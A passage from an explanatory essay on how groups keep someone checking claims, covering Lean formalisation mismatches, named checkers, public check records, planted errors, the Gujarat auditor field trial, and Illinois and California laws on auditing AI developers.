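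Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One bound in the paper requires a function to have four more derivatives than the result it controls. The closest Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker. They don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI said its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A mathematician can therefore rely on Lean for the final theorem, but not for the bound as stated in the paper.

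Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument concerns the hardest conceivable texts, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. *Paper2Lean* (2026) reports an error rate for one AI system, which translated 20 optimization papers. All the code compiled, but human reviewers found that 21 of 494 formal statements (4.3%) did not match the papers.

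If a user with $200 at stake would lose it whenever the statement and the paper differ, comparing them is worth $8.50 to her, nearly as much as a check of the original $2 claim. The true value may be lower, because a mismatch doesn't always make the paper's claim false. If the comparison costs $2, a large group in the mixed equilibrium leaves it undone about 24% of the time, so the free-riding problem has moved from checking the proof to checking the statement.

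The comparison still takes far less work than refereeing a proof, and software can reduce it further. *LeanReviewBench* reports that the main theorem in a Lean project on Brownian motion depends on 227 definitions and results, of which a tool selected 14 for people to review. But someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to read those 14, and a "verified in Lean" label gives other readers a reason to assume someone already has.

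## What arrangements keep someone checking?

Even when software verifies every step of a proof, a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper, and a large group may not do it. Groups have several ways to make sure somebody does such work, but an arrangement that stops people from waiting for each other to do it may still leave it unfunded.

### Naming one person

The cheapest arrangement is to name one person who must check. For the $2 claim, this cuts the expected cost to a group of 100 from $200 to $2 and needs little enforcement. It doesn't help with the $50 check, or when the person named is an assistant who loses nothing if a claim is false.

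In *Lacey v. State Farm*, each of the three lawyers thought the citation check was somebody else's job. Writing one lawyer's name next to "citation check" at the top of the draft would have taken almost no effort and would probably have prevented the misunderstanding. The experimental evidence for naming one checker is indirect. In the Berlin chemical-plant simulation, people checked more when they worked alone than with a partner.

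Once a group names a checker, everyone else relies on her. For the $2 claim, they are right to do so only if she would catch at least 81% of false claims, the threshold for a user who has heard no objection.

### Adding more names

Organisations often respond to a missed error by adding reviewers. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could backfire at American nuclear sites, which had rushed to do so after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Norman (2004) summarises Sagan's reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less*: one fault can defeat all the guards at once, each guard may do less because the others are there, and people who feel safer may take more risks. Similarly, an author who knows that a reviewer will open the sources might stop opening them herself.

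Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. This is plausible, since people in the headline experiments flagged less when others seemed to be present. But if all the reviewers relied on the same drawings, they could have missed the error without anyone shirking.

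How much harm extra people do depends on how quickly each person's effort falls. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's shirking model, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with models in which everyone keeps 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness each time a guard joins. The table applies these assumptions to people checking a claim and gives the chance that at least one catches an error.

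| Checkers | Each loses 15 points | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thinks the collapse to zero is implausible because many sites use large guard forces, and notes that nobody has published data on the size of the effect. In all three models, a second checker helps. The models differ on whether a fourth does, and all are based on the assumption that people miss different errors. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system and found that faults shared by all the guards could make the system worse as it grew. Shirking both wasted effort and made the shared faults more harmful.

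An organisation can avoid much of the shirking by giving each reviewer a different part to check, as the referees did when they split a proof between them. No part then gets a second look, so an organisation should do this only where one careful check is enough.

### A public record of checks

A record of checks lets people who have never met avoid repeating each other's work. A useful entry might read, "Claim 7. Opened the cited report, 2024 edition, and compared page 14 with the figure in the text. They match. R. Singh, 3 March." It gives the claim, method, result and date, and names the person responsible for the check.

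Suppose 100 users come across the claim that costs $2 to check, one after another. The first finds no record of a check, so she checks the claim and records the result. The other 99 read her entry, so the group spends only $2 on checking and nobody has to assign the job. This works only if the first user can't wait for somebody else to check and is willing to record her result, which doesn't benefit her. If recording it takes 50 cents' worth of her time, she might not bother, even though it would save the others up to $198.

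People have the least reason to record checks that find nothing wrong, but readers need those entries too. If the record lists only errors, a missing entry may mean that ten people have confirmed the claim or that nobody has looked. With a complete record, a user of the $2 claim who finds no entry would know that the chance of error is 5% and that she should check it herself. If the record shows one clean check by someone who catches 85% of false claims, the chance of error is about 0.8%, and she can skip the check.

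Readers can't tell from a vague label like "reviewed" whether the reviewer opened the source. Suppose 100 published claims carry that label, but reviewers opened the source for only 60 of them and just corrected the spelling in the other 40. When reviewers do open the source, they catch 85% of false claims.

| What the reader sees | What she does | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| No label | Checks all 100 | $2.00 |
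| "Reviewed", which she takes to mean that someone opened the source | Trusts all 100 | $4.94 |
| A record of what the reviewer did | Trusts 60 and checks 40 | $1.74 |

The label leads her to trust 40 claims that nobody has checked, which more than doubles her costs. Even a reader who knows how reliable the label is gains nothing from it, because she can't tell which 40 to check.

A record that someone has checked a claim helps only if readers see it when they are about to use the claim. Journals publish retraction notices, for example, yet many authors go on citing the retracted papers. The record also has to identify the version of the text, because a later edit can introduce an error into a sentence that someone has already confirmed.

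A reviewer with a deadline and a long form may also fill in entries for checks she hasn't made. Norman argues that the most dedicated workers bypass safety rules that get in the way of their jobs, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. Asking for a detail that the reviewer could know only from opening the source, such as the page number, makes false entries a little harder.

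### Asking people in turn without telling them their place

A visible record can also discourage a check that the group still needs. The jurors in the earlier example each value a correct verdict at $100. Following the evidence takes effort worth $12 and makes a juror right 80% of the time. Suppose a court asks three of them for their views one at a time and stops as soon as two agree.

If each juror hears the earlier views, the second knows that agreeing with the first gives a verdict that is right 80% of the time. Studying the evidence and voting on it herself would raise this to about 90%, provided the third juror does the same if her vote is needed. That improvement is worth $9.60 to the second juror, but the effort costs her $12, so she agrees with the first and the verdict depends on one person's work.

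Now suppose the court picks the order at random and doesn't tell any juror her place or what the others said:

- Her view decides the verdict only if the other two disagree. If both are attentive, this happens 32% of the time.
- The court never asks her if she is last and the other two already agree, so it asks her only about 77% of the time.
- If the court does ask her, the chance that the others disagree is therefore 0.32/0.77, or about 41%.
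- Attention is then worth 0.3 × 41% × $100, or about $12.40, slightly more than it costs.

Each juror now has a reason to pay attention if she expects the others to, and the verdict is correct about 90% of the time. Being asked suggests to a juror that the question may still be open.

*Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition* (Gershkov and Szentes, 2009) proves a general version of this result for groups whose members want the same outcome. One of the best possible ways to collect their information is to pick members at random, one at a time, and tell them neither their position nor what others have reported. It is then an equilibrium for the members picked to acquire the information and report it truthfully.

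This is a mathematical result, and real jurors may not reason so precisely. In the example, the arrangement would stop working if attention cost $13. It also fails if members talk to each other. It would not produce a second check of the $2 claim either. Suppose an organiser asks two users in random order, and each check catches 85% of false claims. A user who expects the other to check gains only about $1.30 from her own check, even if she doesn't know whether she is first.

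Hiding checkers' findings from each other conflicts with keeping a public record, where later checkers can read what earlier ones found. A panel that makes one decision, such as whether to publish a paper, can seal the reports until it decides and publish them afterwards. That doesn't work for a claim that people use every day, because each new user needs the earlier results at once.

### Testing the checkers

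A reviewer who opens every source will often hand in the same report as one who opens none. If 5% of claims are false, a batch of 20 contains no false claims 36% of the time, so finding nothing is weak evidence of laziness. An editor can tell such reviewers apart by planting errors. Suppose the editor hides ten false references in a large batch and removes them before publication. A reviewer who catches 85% of errors will find eight or nine of them, and one who opens every fifth source will find about two.

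Planted false claims can also give a reviewer a reason to check when she has no stake in the claims. If one claim in 50 is planted and missing it costs her more than $100 in lost pay, checking every claim at $2 each costs her less on average than skipping any. This remains true however rare genuine errors become, whereas a bonus for each genuine error found would earn her less as the work improved. However, reviewers may learn to recognise the planted claims, and an editor who forgets to remove one will publish a false claim.

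American nuclear plants test their guards with mock attacks. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*, each plant was tested about once every eight years before September 11, 2001, and about once every three years afterwards. Bunn says the tests have been very useful for finding weaknesses, but the guards know when one is under way, so a guard who shirks on ordinary nights can still do well on the test. Planted references avoid this problem if reviewers know that some references are planted but not which ones.

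Another way to test checkers is to repeat a random sample of their work. Evidence from both the laboratory and the field supports this general kind of accountability. In the Berlin laboratory study, people who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone.

### The auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions. Under the rules, the regulator certified auditors, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements, since plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the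 sample, cost an estimated 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made these changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
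- They had independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure accuracy under the old system, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants that had kept it. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Emissions at plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

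This is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives and that producers respond to better audits. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They report non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had its own effect. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Plants could undermine higher pay with bribes if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors who relied on plants for their next contract would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

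Measuring a boiler's smoke is also easier to repeat than judging whether an AI developer has managed its risks well. Two competent auditors might reach different conclusions about the developer, and paying them to agree could teach each to guess what the other would say.

### Audits required by law

A law can solve the funding problem by making the producer pay for a check whose results everyone can read. It also commits someone to inspecting at a fixed rate, even when the inspections find nothing.

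Illinois has the first American state law that requires independent audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The annual audits begin a year later. California and New York also regulate these developers, but their laws don't require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

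The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act's rules on safety planning and disclosure, and its own safety framework. An audit can therefore expose a developer that falsely claims to have done a risk assessment. But a developer could pass with a weak framework, and the auditor doesn't check the answers users receive.

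Like a good entry in a record of checks, the audit report must list the people involved, the method and the kind of information they reviewed, and it must carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a copy within 30 days but may remove trade secrets and details that could threaten security.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The act forbids payment that depends on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules stop a developer from openly buying a favourable report, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of getting next year's contract. Few companies are likely to meet the revenue threshold, so losing one client could hurt an auditor badly. The act also doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the audits.

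The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million and each later one at most $3 million, which are 0.2% and 0.6% of the smallest covered company's revenue. If an audit cost more than $1 million, a developer that cared only about the fine could save money by skipping its first audit.

The act also makes large developers share the state's cost of administering it. This is a levy, but it doesn't pay for the audits. The state could use the same method to collect audit fees and then assign the auditors itself, which would bring the system closer to the one that worked in Gujarat. (The money there came from research funds, so the trial didn't test whether companies would accept such a levy.)

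California is regulating auditors instead. AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A state agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not sell or conduct the audits the law covers. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the register. According to CIO Dive, the governor signed SB 813 the same day, which establishes how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

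A registered auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can still hope for an offer once the audit ends.

The register may have little to regulate at first. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes the covered audits as those that a state law already requires. If the final law uses the same definition, it requires no new audits. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that running the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under the July 2025 version.

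### Comparing the arrangements

The first three arrangements in the table require few resources, but they rely on people who already have some reason to check, while the others can give people a reason.

| Arrangement | Cause it removes | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named checker | Waiting for others | The check itself | Indirect, from laboratory experiments |
| Public record, including clean checks | Assumed verification and repeated work | Time to write each entry | Mostly arithmetic |
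| Hidden position | Relying on earlier reports | An organiser, and results that stay sealed until the decision | Mathematical proof |
| Planted errors or repeated checks | Careless or dishonest checking | Preparing the plants, or repeating a sample (20% in Gujarat) | Laboratory experiments, and one field trial of a package |
| Audits required by law | No single user can justify the cost | Audit fees and state administration | None yet for AI; Gujarat's old system often produced false reports |
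| Auditors whom the audited company neither chooses nor pays | Leniency towards clients | About 21,000 rupees more per audit in Gujarat | The same field trial |
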